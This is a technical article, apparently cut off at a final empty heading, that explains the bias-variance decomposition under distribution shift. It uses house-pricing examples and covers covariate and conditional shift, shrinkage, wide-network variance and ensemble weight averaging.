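# The Bias-Variance Trade-off under Distribution Shift

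## Bias, variance and distribution shift

The bias-variance trade-off is a tension between two sources of error in predictive models. A very rigid model has high bias because it misses real patterns in its data, while a very flexible one has high variance because it fits accidents of its training examples. Practitioners look for a point between these extremes, usually by checking each candidate model on data held out of training. This check works as long as future cases resemble past ones. Under distribution shift they don't, as when a hospital adopts a diagnostic model built on another hospital's patients, or a bank applies last year's credit model to this year's borrowers. Bias and variance still account for the model's errors after a shift, but the balance that suited the old data may not suit the new data.

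### How squared error splits

A regression model predicts a number, the label $y$, from a set of inputs $x$. For example, it might predict a home's sale price from its floor area and location. No model gets every price right, because two identical flats can sell for different prices. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean label for the given input, $f(x)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$, as Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) prove in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. The scatter of prices around that mean is the noise, with variance $\sigma^2(x)$.

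A real model comes from a finite training set $D$, say a thousand recorded sales. A different thousand sales from the same market would have produced a somewhat different model. Write $\hat f_D(x)$ for the prediction of the model fitted to $D$, and $\bar f(x)=\mathbb{E}_D[\hat f_D(x)]$ for the average of that prediction over all the training sets of the same size that the market might have supplied. The error on a new sale then has three parts:

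$$y-\hat f_D(x)=\big[y-f(x)\big]+\big[f(x)-\bar f(x)\big]+\big[\bar f(x)-\hat f_D(x)\big].$$

Now square both sides and average over the new label and over $D$, keeping $x$ fixed. All the cross terms vanish. The first bracket averages to zero and is independent of the training set, which disposes of its products with the other two. The second bracket is a fixed number once $x$ is fixed, and the third averages to zero over training sets, so their product goes as well. What remains is the bias-variance decomposition:

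$$\mathbb{E}_{D,y}\big[(y-\hat f_D(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\bar f(x)-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat f_D(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

At an input $x$, bias is the difference between the mean label and the model's average prediction over training sets. Variance is the spread of predictions from different training sets around that average, and noise is the spread of the possible labels for the same input around their mean. Averaging squared bias, variance and noise over the test inputs gives one number for each. Squared bias and variance add up to the excess error, which is the error above the noise that no predictor can remove. Bias here is a numerical difference and does not imply unfair treatment of social groups, the usual meaning of the word in public debate about algorithms.

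Papers differ in what they average over when they compute bias and variance. Two neural networks trained on identical data will differ if they start from different random weights, and some researchers count that spread as variance while others treat it separately. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, trace many contradictory results in the field to such choices. They point out that averaging over random starts as well as data gives the bias of an ensemble of networks, which can differ from the bias of a single network. Work on distribution shift commonly uses the wider definition, in which variance covers both training sets and training runs. Figures computed under the two definitions are not directly comparable.

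*A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) extends the exact three-way split from squared error to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. In this general version, the prediction with the smallest expected divergence from the fitted models replaces the plain average $\bar f$.

### The classical trade-off

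Suppose an estate agent prices a flat by averaging the $k$ most similar recent sales, a method called $k$-nearest neighbours. With $k=1$, the estimate includes all the noise in a single sale price. With $k=25$, the noise largely cancels. For a fixed set of training inputs the variance is $\sigma^2/k$, a twenty-fifth of its value at $k=1$. But the twenty-fifth most similar sale may not be very similar, and averaging over such sales blurs real price differences between streets. When $k$ equals the number of recorded sales, every home gets the same estimate, which varies little from one training set to the next but is badly biased almost everywhere.

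Other methods also have a setting that controls flexibility, such as the width of a neural network or the degree of a polynomial. The textbook passages collected in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) all describe bias falling and variance rising as flexibility increases. Geman and colleagues wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." Bias usually falls quickly at first and then levels off while variance keeps rising, so their sum forms a U when plotted against flexibility.

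Regularisation pulls a fitted model toward a simpler or default one. Ridge regression, the standard example, fits a linear model by minimising the squared error on the training data plus a penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the coefficients toward zero, which lowers variance and generally adds bias.

Someone with one training set who does not know $f$ cannot measure bias and variance separately, but can still look for the bottom of the U by comparing models on held-out sales. A sale not used in the fitting is a fresh draw from the market, so the average squared error on such sales estimates squared bias plus variance plus noise. The noise is the same for every candidate model, so the candidate with the lowest held-out error also has the lowest excess error, up to sampling error. Cross-validation makes fuller use of scarce data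 by splitting the sales into ten parts, fitting on nine, scoring on the tenth, and rotating until each part has served once as the test set. Geman and colleagues reproduce a classic case in which a smooth curve has to be recovered from 100 noisy points. One setting of the smoothing parameter controls variance at the expense of bias, another does the reverse, and cross-validation selects a compromise without using the true curve.

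Many models show the U-shaped curve, but it does not follow from the decomposition. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, explains that the decomposition holds for any estimator but does not require bias and variance to move in opposite directions. Double descent is the best-known exception to the U shape. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, fitted models with more and more random features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error followed the usual U and rose to a peak where the number of features matched the number of images, the point at which the model could just fit every training label. With more features, it fell below the bottom of the U. Models beyond the peak are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples.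 Many exact fits exist there, and the fitting procedure selects one with small coefficients, which tends to be smooth. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calculates the variance for a linear model. It equals the noise variance when the ratio of parameters to examples is 0.5, rises to nine times the noise variance at 0.9, and equals the noise variance again at 2, though by then half of the true signal's variance has turned into squared bias. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, measured both bias and variance falling as neural networks grew wider. The peak is less of a practical concern than its fame suggests. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that it should disappear under suitable regularisation and that scaling studies of language models generally do not show it.

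### When the test data come from elsewhere

Held-out sales are a fair test of a model only if future sales come from the same market. Let $S$ be the source distribution, which produced the training data, and $T$ the target distribution, which produces the cases the model will be used on. Data from $S$ are called in-distribution (ID), and data from a $T$ that differs from $S$ are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The correct mean answers for an input $x$ are $f_S(x)$ under $S$ and $f_T(x)$ under $T$, which may differ.

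The derivation above goes through unchanged. It worked at one fixed $x$ and relied on the test label being independent of the training set, which remains true when the label comes from another distribution. Averaging over target inputs at the end gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{D\sim S}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[(y-\hat f_D(x))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\Big[\big(\bar f_S(x)-f_T(x)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_{D\sim S}\big(\hat f_D(x)\big)+\sigma_T^2(x)\Big].$$

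Here $\bar f_S$ is the average prediction over source training sets. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use this form, with noise-free labels, to analyse image classifiers. The inner average still runs over training sets from $S$, because the model is trained only on source data. The outer average runs over inputs from $T$, and the bias is now the difference between $\bar f_S$ and $f_T$. A model's bias and variance therefore depend on the distribution on which it is evaluated. Geman and colleagues had already noted in 1992 that the same estimator may be biased under some distributions and unbiased under others.

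The identity therefore still holds, but a low ID error no longer implies a low OOD error, which undermines the case for choosing a model by its ID score. Suppose an estate agency works in a city where 95 per cent of sales are flats and 5 per cent are large houses. Model A has an excess error of 1 on flats and 40 on houses, in some squared unit of money, while model B has 3 on flats and 5 on houses. Averaged over the city's sales, A scores 2.95 and B scores 3.10, so the agency correctly chooses A on validation error. It then opens an office in a suburb where 80 per cent of sales are houses. Neither model has changed, and homes of a given kind fetch the same prices as before, but A's excess error is now 32.2 and B's is 4.6. Model A is still ID-optimal, meaning that it has the lowest expected error on the training distribution among the models considered, but its excess error in the suburb is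 seven times B's.

In Zhao's general relation, target risk equals source risk plus a term for the change in distribution. The equation by itself only defines this term, and the difficulty is in determining how large it can be. Theoretical work such as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) tries to bound the target error by the source error plus some measure of the distance between the two distributions. Any such bound requires an assumption about the shift, because if $T$ can be any distribution, a predictor can be perfect on every source example and arbitrarily bad on the target.

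### Covariate shift and conditional shift

The move to the suburb is a covariate shift, because the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) defines this as $P_S(x)\neq P_T(x)$ with the same $P(y\mid x)$ in both distributions. The correct function therefore stays the same, so $f_S=f_T$ wherever both are defined. Only the weights in the outer average change, shifting toward inputs that may have been rare in the training data.

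A conditional shift is a change in the mean label for a given input, so that $f_S\neq f_T$. If interest rates fall and every home in the city sells for more than an identical home did last year, the inputs are unchanged but the correct prices are higher. Papers also call this concept shift, regression shift or correlation shift, and Ramé and colleagues call covariate shift "diversity shift". The terms for conditional shift are not exact synonyms, because concept shift often means any change in $P(y\mid x)$, including one that makes prices more variable without changing their mean. Such a change affects the noise term but not the bias.

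Real shifts often mix the two kinds. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) shows that the mixture always comes apart exactly. Let $t$ mark whether an example belongs to the training or the test data, and let $I$ denote mutual information, the number of bits that one variable carries about another. Then

$$I(x,y;t)=I(x;t)+I(y;t\mid x),$$

where the first term on the right measures covariate shift and the second concept shift. The paper's illustration is a model that predicts cholesterol from blood pressure, built on patients selected because they complained of chest pain. Selection of that sort can change which blood pressures appear in the data, and it can also change the cholesterol level typical of a given blood pressure.

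A covariate shift can be detected from unlabeled target inputs. Cross-validation can then correct the model's score by using importance weights, which weight each held-out example according to how common its input is in the target. A conditional shift does not show up in the inputs, so detecting it requires target labels or outside knowledge of what has changed.

The simplest shift of each kind changes only an average, and the two are easy to confuse. An input mean shift is a change in the average input under a fixed rule. A label mean shift is a change in the average label while the distribution of inputs stays the same, so the rule must have changed. Suppose that homes in a city sell on average for 50,000 euros plus 3,000 euros per square metre, and that the average home measures 70 square metres. The average price is then 260,000 euros. If next year's homes average 90 square metres under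 the same rule, the average price rises to 320,000 euros. It also rises to 320,000 euros if the homes stay the same but each sells for 60,000 euros more. Average prices alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases. A model that matched the old rule exactly would remain unbiased in the first case, but in the second it would underprice every home by 60,000 euros, adding the square of that amount to its expected error.

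## How a shifted mean becomes squared error

The squared error that a uniform price rise adds also appears in a model with no inputs, which is simple enough to work out in full, including the error from a finite training set.

### A model that predicts an average

Suppose the training labels have mean $m_S$ and variance $\sigma^2$, while the test labels have mean $m_T$. For every case, the model predicts the average $\bar y$ of its $n$ independent training labels. The expected value of $\bar y$ over training sets is $m_S$, so the model has no ID bias. Its ID excess error is therefore just the variance of $\bar y$, which is $\sigma^2/n$.

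At test the best constant prediction is $m_T$. The distance from the model's prediction to this target has two parts:

$$\bar y-m_T=(\bar y-m_S)+(m_S-m_T).$$

Squaring and averaging over training sets removes the cross term, as in the bias-variance decomposition, and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar y-m_T)^2\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+(m_T-m_S)^2.$$

The variance is the same as in training, and the shift contributes only squared bias. A rise and a fall of the same size add the same error, and doubling the shift quadruples that error.

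Only the first term depends on $n$. With a noise variance of 1 and a shift of 1, a model trained on 25 labels has an excess error of 0.04 ID and 1.04 OOD. With 2,500 labels, the figures are 0.0004 and 1.0004. Using a hundred times as much data removes 99 per cent of the ID excess error but less than 4 per cent of the OOD excess error. The model trained on 2,500 labels looks almost perfect on held-out data from the training distribution, but its OOD excess error is about 2,500 times its ID excess error, compared with 26 times for the model trained on 25 labels.

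Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, worked out how much such data can help. Google had a small panel of consumers recruited by probability sampling and a potentially much larger panel of people who had opted in. If the two panels' means differ by $\delta$, the large panel's average estimates the right mean with expected squared error $\sigma^2/N+\delta^2$, where $N$ is the panel's size and $\sigma^2$ its noise variance. Chen and colleagues found that, even with the best possible weighting of the two averages, an unlimited number of shifted observations is worth at most $\sigma^2/\delta^2$ extra observations from the right population, where $\sigma^2$ is now the noise variance in the small panel. This limit is one observation when the shift equals the standard deviation of the noise, and a hundred when the shift is a tenth as large.

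Shifted data can still be worth using when there is little else. Twenty-five training labels with a shift of 0.5 give an error of 0.29, which is lower than the error from averaging three labels from the test distribution (0.33) but higher than the error from averaging four (0.25). Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that a forecaster may do best to keep some data from before a structural break, which adds bias but lowers variance. However, the right weight for the shifted data depends on $\delta$. In simulations of a single mean by Chen and colleagues, no method that estimated the weight from the data beat the small sample alone at every size of shift. But they proved that a combined estimator can do so in regressions with five or more coefficients, given normally distributed noise and enough data in the small sample.

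Economists call such a change a location shift. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, blames location shifts for the forecasting failures of the 2008 recession. A model that forecast US output from past output kept predicting increases while output was falling sharply. COMPASS, a Bank of England model later run on the same period, also forecast movement in the wrong direction. Such errors repeat with the same sign because the forecasts keep returning to a mean that no longer applies. Values of national output are far from independent, so the formula above does not predict how large the errors should have been, but it does explain why a good fit to past data did not prevent them. The mean label is the best prediction under squared error only if it is the mean of the test distribution.

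### When bias helps

So far the model has been unbiased on its training distribution. Now let it predict $a\bar y$, where $a$ is a multiplier chosen in advance. A value below 1 shrinks the prediction toward zero, as ridge regression does. If the labels being predicted have mean $m$, the excess error is

$$(a\,m_S-m)^2+\frac{a^2\sigma^2}{n},$$

with squared bias first and variance second. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives the best multiplier,

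$$a^*=\frac{m_S\,m}{m_S^2+\sigma^2/n}.$$

Take $m_S=2$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $n=25$, so that the denominator is 4.04. For ID data, $m$ is also 2, and the best multiplier is $4/4.04$, or 0.990. This very slight shrinkage comes from the ordinary bias-variance trade-off. If the test mean is 1, the best multiplier is 0.495, and if it is 3, the best multiplier is 1.485. The table gives the excess error of each choice.

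| Multiplier $a$ | ID ($m=2$) | OOD if $m_T=1$ | OOD if $m_T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.495 | 1.03 | 0.01 | 4.05 |
| 0.990 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 1.485 | 1.03 | 3.97 | 0.09 |

If the mean falls to 1, heavy shrinkage cuts the OOD error from 1.00 to 0.01, but the ID error is 26 times as high as the ID-optimal model's. Very little of this gain comes from lower variance. The shrunken model's average prediction, 0.99, happens to be almost exactly the new mean. If the mean rises to 3 instead, the same model's OOD error is nearly four times the ID-optimal model's. The best multiplier is then above 1, which in ridge regression would require a negative penalty.

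Leaving variance aside, bias therefore helps if and only if it moves the average prediction in the direction of the shift by less than twice the shift's size. For example, when the mean drops from 2 to 1, any average prediction between 0 and 2 is better than the unbiased model's prediction of 2, and any below 0 is worse.

The multipliers 0.495 and 1.485 have the same ID error because that error is a parabola in $a$ with its minimum at 0.990, midway between them. Even someone who knew the training distribution perfectly would judge the two models equally poor, but 0.495 is close to ideal if the mean is about to fall, and 1.485 is close to ideal if it is about to rise.

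### Why training data do not give the direction

Training labels carry information about $m_S$ but none about $m_T$, unless something links the two. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that, in a model with inputs, unlabeled cases from the target do not in general provide this link. Knowing the whole source distribution and the distribution of target inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy, unless further assumptions leave only one possible relation between input and label in the target.

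Their example has two classes, and the inputs in each follow their own bell curve. At test time, the mixture of the two curves changes. This could be a covariate shift, in which each input keeps its old class probabilities, or a change in how common the classes are, in which each class keeps its old distribution of inputs. The observable data are the same in both cases, but the same classifier has different error rates, so any method that estimates the error correctly in one case will get it wrong in the other.

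Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method that estimates target accuracy as the share of target examples on which the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, so many benchmark shifts evidently change the inputs in detectable ways. A pure label mean shift doesn't change the inputs, so the method's accuracy estimate would stay the same.

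A structural assumption can sometimes make up for the missing labels. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, assume that at least one candidate representation of the inputs works in both distributions. Source data alone may then be enough to identify it, because the wrong representation may classify the source badly. But they also construct a case where two candidates, one using only a point's horizontal position and the other only its vertical position, fit the source equally well and disagree about the target. No amount of source data and unlabeled target data can show which one works on the target, though a fairly small number of labeled target points would.

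*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) derives how many such labels are needed to choose between models in linear regression. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two candidate models' target errors. Even with infinite source data, any algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\Delta$ labeled target examples to reliably match the better candidate. Ordinary cross-validation on the target examples may need on the order of $1/\Delta^2$. For a difference of 0.01, that is roughly 100 examples versus 10,000, ignoring constants. Large differences take far fewer labels to detect. The multipliers 0.495 and 1.485 differ by almost 4 in OOD error under either shift, so a handful of target labels would usually be enough to choose between them.

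Measuring the shift itself also requires labels from both the source and the target, which is why *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) leaves conditional shift out of its scope. Noise makes the shift harder to measure. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* includes a synthetic test in which each case has ten inputs and every conditional label mean rises by exactly 1.0 from source to target. The paper's estimate of the shift stays close to 1.0 when the noise has a standard deviation of up to 0.5, but is too high when the noise is much larger than the shift.

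Suppose a modeller knows that the mean will move but not which way, and $m_T$ is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Averaged over the two possibilities, the multiplier 0.990 has an OOD error of 1.04, while 0.495 and 1.485 both have 2.03. More generally, if $m_T$ is random with mean $m_S$ and variance $\tau^2$, the expected OOD error of every multiplier is its ID error plus $\tau^2$. The ranking of the models therefore does not change, and the ID-optimal one still has the lowest expected OOD error.

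In *Learning under random distributional shifts*, Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023) prove a related result for models with inputs. They study predictions such as whether an asylum seeker will find work in a given region, where the relation between a person's background and the outcome drifts from one period to the next. In their model, each period's drift is random, with no preferred direction. They compare three ways of using older data and find that the most recent drift adds the same error to all three, equal to the strength of the drift multiplied by the variance in the outcome that the inputs leave unexplained. They reason that unexplained variance points to unmeasured influences on the outcome, which can also change over time.

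The argument here depends heavily on the assumption that shifts have no preferred direction. House prices in a period of inflation are more likely to rise than to fall, and an agency that knows this has good reason to bias its model upward. That knowledge has to come from outside the single training distribution, for instance from earlier periods or an economic forecast.

### The same calculation with inputs

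Ramé and colleagues extend the calculation to models whose predictions depend on an input $x$. As before, $f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ are the correct mean answers and $\bar f_S(x)$ is the model's average prediction. For any input that can occur in both distributions,

$$f_T(x)-\bar f_S(x)=\big[f_T(x)-f_S(x)\big]+\big[f_S(x)-\bar f_S(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in the correct answer, and the second is the gap that already existed on the training distribution. Squaring the sum gives three terms. Inputs that never occur in the source need a fourth, because $f_S$ has no definition there. Write $\mathcal X_S$ and $\mathcal X_T$ for the sets of inputs that can occur in source and target, and $p_T(x)$ for the density of target inputs. The squared bias on the target is then

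$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[(f_T-\bar f_S)^2\big]={}&\underbrace{\int_{\mathcal X_T\cap\mathcal X_S}(f_T-f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx}_{\text{conditional shift}}
+\underbrace{\int_{\mathcal X_T\cap\mathcal X_S}(f_S-\bar f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx}_{\text{ID bias, weighted by target inputs}}\\
&+\underbrace{2\int_{\mathcal X_T\cap\mathcal X_S}(f_T-f_S)(f_S-\bar f_S)\,p_T\,dx}_{\text{interaction}}
+\underbrace{\int_{\mathcal X_T\setminus\mathcal X_S}(f_T-\bar f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx}_{\text{inputs never seen in training}}.
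\end{aligned}$$

Ramé and colleagues derive this for noise-free labels, but noise would not change the squared bias.

The interaction term determines whether ID bias helps or hurts. In the table's first row, $a=0.495$ and the average prediction is 0.99, so the ID gap $f_S-\bar f_S$ is 1.01. If the mean falls to 1, the shift term is 1.00, the ID bias term is 1.02 and the interaction is $2\times(-1)\times1.01=-2.02$, so the three almost cancel. If the mean rises to 3, the interaction is $+2.02$ and the squared bias is 4.04. The interaction is negative when the model's average prediction and the new answer are mostly on the same side of the old answer. Ramé and colleagues say this can happen "by chance".

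When a model's predictions depend on inputs, the interaction between bias and shift is the average of their product over the target cases, so the bias can help on some inputs and hurt on others. If a pricing model undervalues large houses and overvalues small flats, a general fall in prices would offset its bias on the houses and add to its bias on the flats. Whether the bias helps overall depends on how many of each the target contains.

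A small ID bias can matter much more after a shift than before it. Lowering the multiplier from 0.990 to 0.950 raises the ID excess error by less than 0.01, but it lowers the OOD error from 1.00 to 0.85 if the mean drops to 1, and raises it from 1.08 to 1.25 if the mean rises to 3. On the training distribution, the bias adds only its square to the error, which is tiny for a small bias. After the shift, it also adds or subtracts twice the product of the bias and the shift. Two models with nearly the same error on held-out training data can therefore differ noticeably OOD.

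Suppose next that the ID bias is at most some small number $\epsilon$ at every source input. The ID bias term is then at most $\epsilon^2$, and the interaction is at most a constant times $\epsilon$, as long as the change from $f_S$ to $f_T$ is bounded. The identity reduces to

$$\text{OOD squared bias}=\text{conditional shift}+\text{error on unseen inputs}+O(\epsilon).$$

This generalizes $(m_T-m_S)^2$. If a model has learned the source perfectly on average, its squared bias equals the squared change in the correct answer, averaged over the target's inputs, plus its error on unseen inputs. If the change from $f_S$ to $f_T$ has no bound, the result weakens to an upper bound of twice the shift term, plus the error on unseen inputs and a remainder of order $\epsilon^2$. Ramé and colleagues consider the small-bias assumption reasonable for a large network trained long enough on plenty of representative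 data. The assumption would fail for a network stopped early in training.

A conditional shift can increase squared error even when the average label stays the same, because errors are squared before they are averaged and so cannot cancel out. In the earlier example, homes sold for 50,000 euros plus 3,000 euros per square metre, and the average home measured 70 square metres. If the rule changes to 120,000 euros plus 2,000 euros per square metre, the average price is still 260,000 euros, but a model of the old rule now undervalues small homes and overvalues large ones by 1,000 euros for each square metre of difference from 70. If the standard deviation of floor area is 20 square metres, the root-mean-square error is 20,000 euros, and the average squared bias is 20,000 squared, or 400 million. An agency that checked only whether its prices were right on average would miss this error.

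Ramé and colleagues illustrate a severe conditional shift with ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours correlate with their labels. In the hardest version, the correlation reverses between training and test. A network trained in the standard way classified 10.3 per cent of the test images correctly. Averaging the weights of 20 networks, which reduces variance but not bias, gave 10.6 per cent. Invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for a predictor that is optimal in every training environment at once, scored 10.2 per cent when the model was selected on validation images from the training environments, and 58.5 per cent when it was selected on validation images from the test environment. The squared-error identity does not apply directly to accuracies, but these results fit its main implication, because the information needed to choose the better model was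 in the target labels.

### Where the result applies

The exact term $(m_T-m_S)^2$ is specific to squared error, and other losses penalize the same change differently. Suppose that 90 per cent of training cases with a certain input belong to class 1, but only 70 per cent do at test. Class 1 is still the best guess, so a classifier judged on accuracy has no excess error, even though the mean label has moved by 0.2. If the share instead falls from 55 to 45 per cent, the mean moves only half as far, but the best guess changes, and the error rate of a classifier that keeps predicting class 1 is 10 percentage points higher than necessary. Under cross-entropy, as under squared error, any change in the probabilities produces excess loss, but the excess is a divergence between the old and new probabilities rather than the square of their difference.

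The result also requires the mean label for a given input to change, not just the spread of labels around it. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) accordingly defines covariate shift by requiring source and target to share the same regression function, and lets the rest of the label distribution differ.

Whether such a change occurs can depend on which inputs the model uses. In the earlier example, homes grow larger while the price rule stays the same. A model that predicts the average price for every home then undervalues the new ones by 60,000 euros on average, just as if the rule itself had changed. Leaving out an input whose distribution shifts can thus turn a covariate shift into a conditional shift, given the inputs that remain.

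For a model that does have the right inputs and has learned the correct function, covariate shift adds no term like $(m_T-m_S)^2$. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives the corresponding bound. When the conditional mean is unchanged,

$$\text{target excess error}\le\rho\times\text{source excess error},$$

where $\rho$ is the largest value of the target density of an input divided by its source density. In the estate agency's move to the suburb, houses went from 5 to 80 per cent of sales, so $\rho$ is 16. Model A had an excess error of 2.95 in the city, which the bound allows to grow to 47.2, and the actual figure in the suburb was 32.2. The multiplier can be painfully large, but it multiplies something that more data can reduce. If the source excess error goes to zero as the training set grows, the target excess error goes to zero with it. Under a label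 mean shift it stops at the square of the shift.

The guarantee does not hold when the target contains inputs that the source never produces, because $\rho$ is then infinite. Even if the true relation is the same everywhere, the training data do not determine the model's predictions in the new region, so its error there can be any size.

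## Which shifts raise bias and which raise variance

A label mean shift changes a model's bias but not its variance. The same is true of any conditional shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged, because variance depends on the model's predictions and not on the correct answers.

A covariate shift changes how often each input occurs. Bias and variance both differ from input to input, so the shift can raise or lower the average of either. If the model has almost no bias at any input, only the variance can grow much. The common association of covariate shift with variance depends on this condition, which trained image classifiers do not always meet.

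Fitting a straight line shows how the variance grows. Suppose an agency fits price against floor area using 25 sales, with floor areas that average 70 square metres and have a standard deviation of 20. If the true relation is a line and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the variance of the predicted price for a home of area $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{25}\left[1+\left(\frac{x-70}{20}\right)^2\right].$$

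The variance of the prediction is $0.04\sigma^2$ at 70 square metres and $0.40\sigma^2$ at 130, because a small error in the slope matters more the farther a home's size is from the average. Over homes like those in the training data, the variance averages $0.08\sigma^2$. If the average size rises to 90 square metres and the spread stays the same, the average variance rises to $0.12\sigma^2$. The bias stays at zero throughout.

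### A variance formula for wide networks

Ramé and colleagues derive a similar result for neural networks. They hold the training set and the initial weights fixed, so their variance is the spread between training runs that differ in other ways, such as the order of the examples or the learning rate. They also assume that the network is wide enough to behave like a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at similar inputs are correlated. A kernel $K(x,x')$, which depends only on the initial weights, measures the similarity. Once the process has been fitted to $n$ training inputs, its variance at a new input is

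$$\mathrm{var}(x)=K(x,x)-k(x)^{\top}K_S^{-1}k(x),$$

where $k(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the training inputs, and the matrix $K_S$ holds the similarities among the training inputs themselves. The first term is the variance before training, and the second is the reduction due to the data. Labels do not appear anywhere.

A further assumption makes $K_S$ easy to invert. Every training input has the same similarity $\lambda_S$ to itself, and any two different training inputs have a similarity of at most some tiny $\epsilon$. The variance is then approximately

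$$\mathrm{var}(x)\approx K(x,x)-\frac{1}{\lambda_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x,x_i)^2.$$

If $\lambda_S$ and $K(x,x)$ are both 1, the variance is zero at a training input. At a new input with a similarity of 0.8 to one training example and zero to the others, it is $1-0.64=0.36$. If that similarity is only 0.3, the variance is 0.91, because fitting the training set hardly constrains predictions far from the data. At zero similarity it is 1, the same as without training.

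Averaging over a set of target inputs and rearranging gives the paper's Proposition 3:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in X_T}\big[\mathrm{var}(x)\big]=\frac{n}{2\lambda_S}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(X_S,X_T)+\lambda_T-\frac{n}{2\lambda_S}\,\beta_T+O(\epsilon).$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two samples. Its square is the average similarity within the training inputs, plus the average within the target inputs, minus twice the average between the two sets, with similarity measured here by $K^2$. The other two quantities depend only on the target: $\lambda_T$ is the average of $K(x,x)$, and $\beta_T$ is the average of $K^2$ over pairs of different target inputs. For a given target, the variance therefore rises with the squared MMD between the training and target inputs. More data at the same average similarity lowers the variance, despite the factor $n$, because $\beta_T$ cancels against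 part of the MMD. This leaves $\lambda_T$ minus $n/\lambda_S$ times the average squared similarity between training and target inputs.

The proposition compares different training sets for one target. Two targets at the same distance from the training data can still have different variances, because $\lambda_T$ and $\beta_T$ may differ. Near-zero similarity between training examples is also a strong assumption. Ramé and colleagues note that similarities in trained networks tend to form blocks of related examples, and they only sketch an upper bound for that case.

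High variance away from the training data makes models with similar ID accuracy behave differently OOD, a problem D'Amour and colleagues named underspecification. Held-out source examples lie close to the training data, where different runs mostly agree. The same runs can disagree widely on distant inputs, and their ID scores do little to predict which will do better there.

### What averaging removes

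One response to such disagreement is to train $M$ models and average their predictions. If all the models come from the same training procedure, the expected value of the average is $\bar f_S(x)$, just as it is for a single model, so the squared bias does not change. The variance does. Ramé and colleagues adapt a known decomposition for such ensembles to the target distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{OOD error}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\Big[\mathrm{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\mathrm{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{cov}\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

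Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance between two models' predictions for the same input. The last term applies only when the weights are averaged instead of the predictions.

If each model has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 4, and the covariance between models is 1, a single model has an error of 6. Averaging five models lowers the error to 3.6, and averaging twenty lowers it to 3.15. The error stays above 3, the sum of the squared bias and the covariance, however many models are averaged. If a conditional shift raises the squared bias to 10, averaging twenty models still reduces the error by 2.85, but only from 14 to 11.15.

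The covariance depends on what the models have in common. Networks trained on the same data share errors caused by the quirks of that data, and averaging does not cancel them. If the models are identical, the covariance equals the variance and averaging does not reduce the variance.

Running twenty networks on every input takes a lot of compute, so Ramé and colleagues average the networks' weights and run the single network that results, a method they call DiWA (diverse weight averaging). When the networks' weights are close together, predictions change almost linearly with the weights, so averaging the weights is nearly the same as averaging the predictions. The difference is of order $\bar\Delta^2$, the expected squared distance between the average and the network farthest from it. Networks that differ more have a lower covariance, but they may be too far apart to average.

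The weight-averaging method starts every run from the same pretrained network and varies the training settings only mildly. On the art images of OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, 20 networks trained this way scored 67.3 per cent with averaged weights and 66.1 per cent with averaged predictions. When the final layers started from different random weights, averaged weights scored 65.0 per cent and averaged predictions 67.5 per cent. With extreme training settings, averaged weights scored only 56.6 per cent, against 64.3 per cent for averaged predictions.

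Differences in the training data can cause the same problem. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) describes training two copies of a network on separate subsets of the data. Deep networks ended up in different low-error regions, with a barrier of much worse networks between them. Networks with one hidden layer had no such barrier, although accuracy still fell by up to 5 per cent along the path.

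### Averaging on real and artificial shifts

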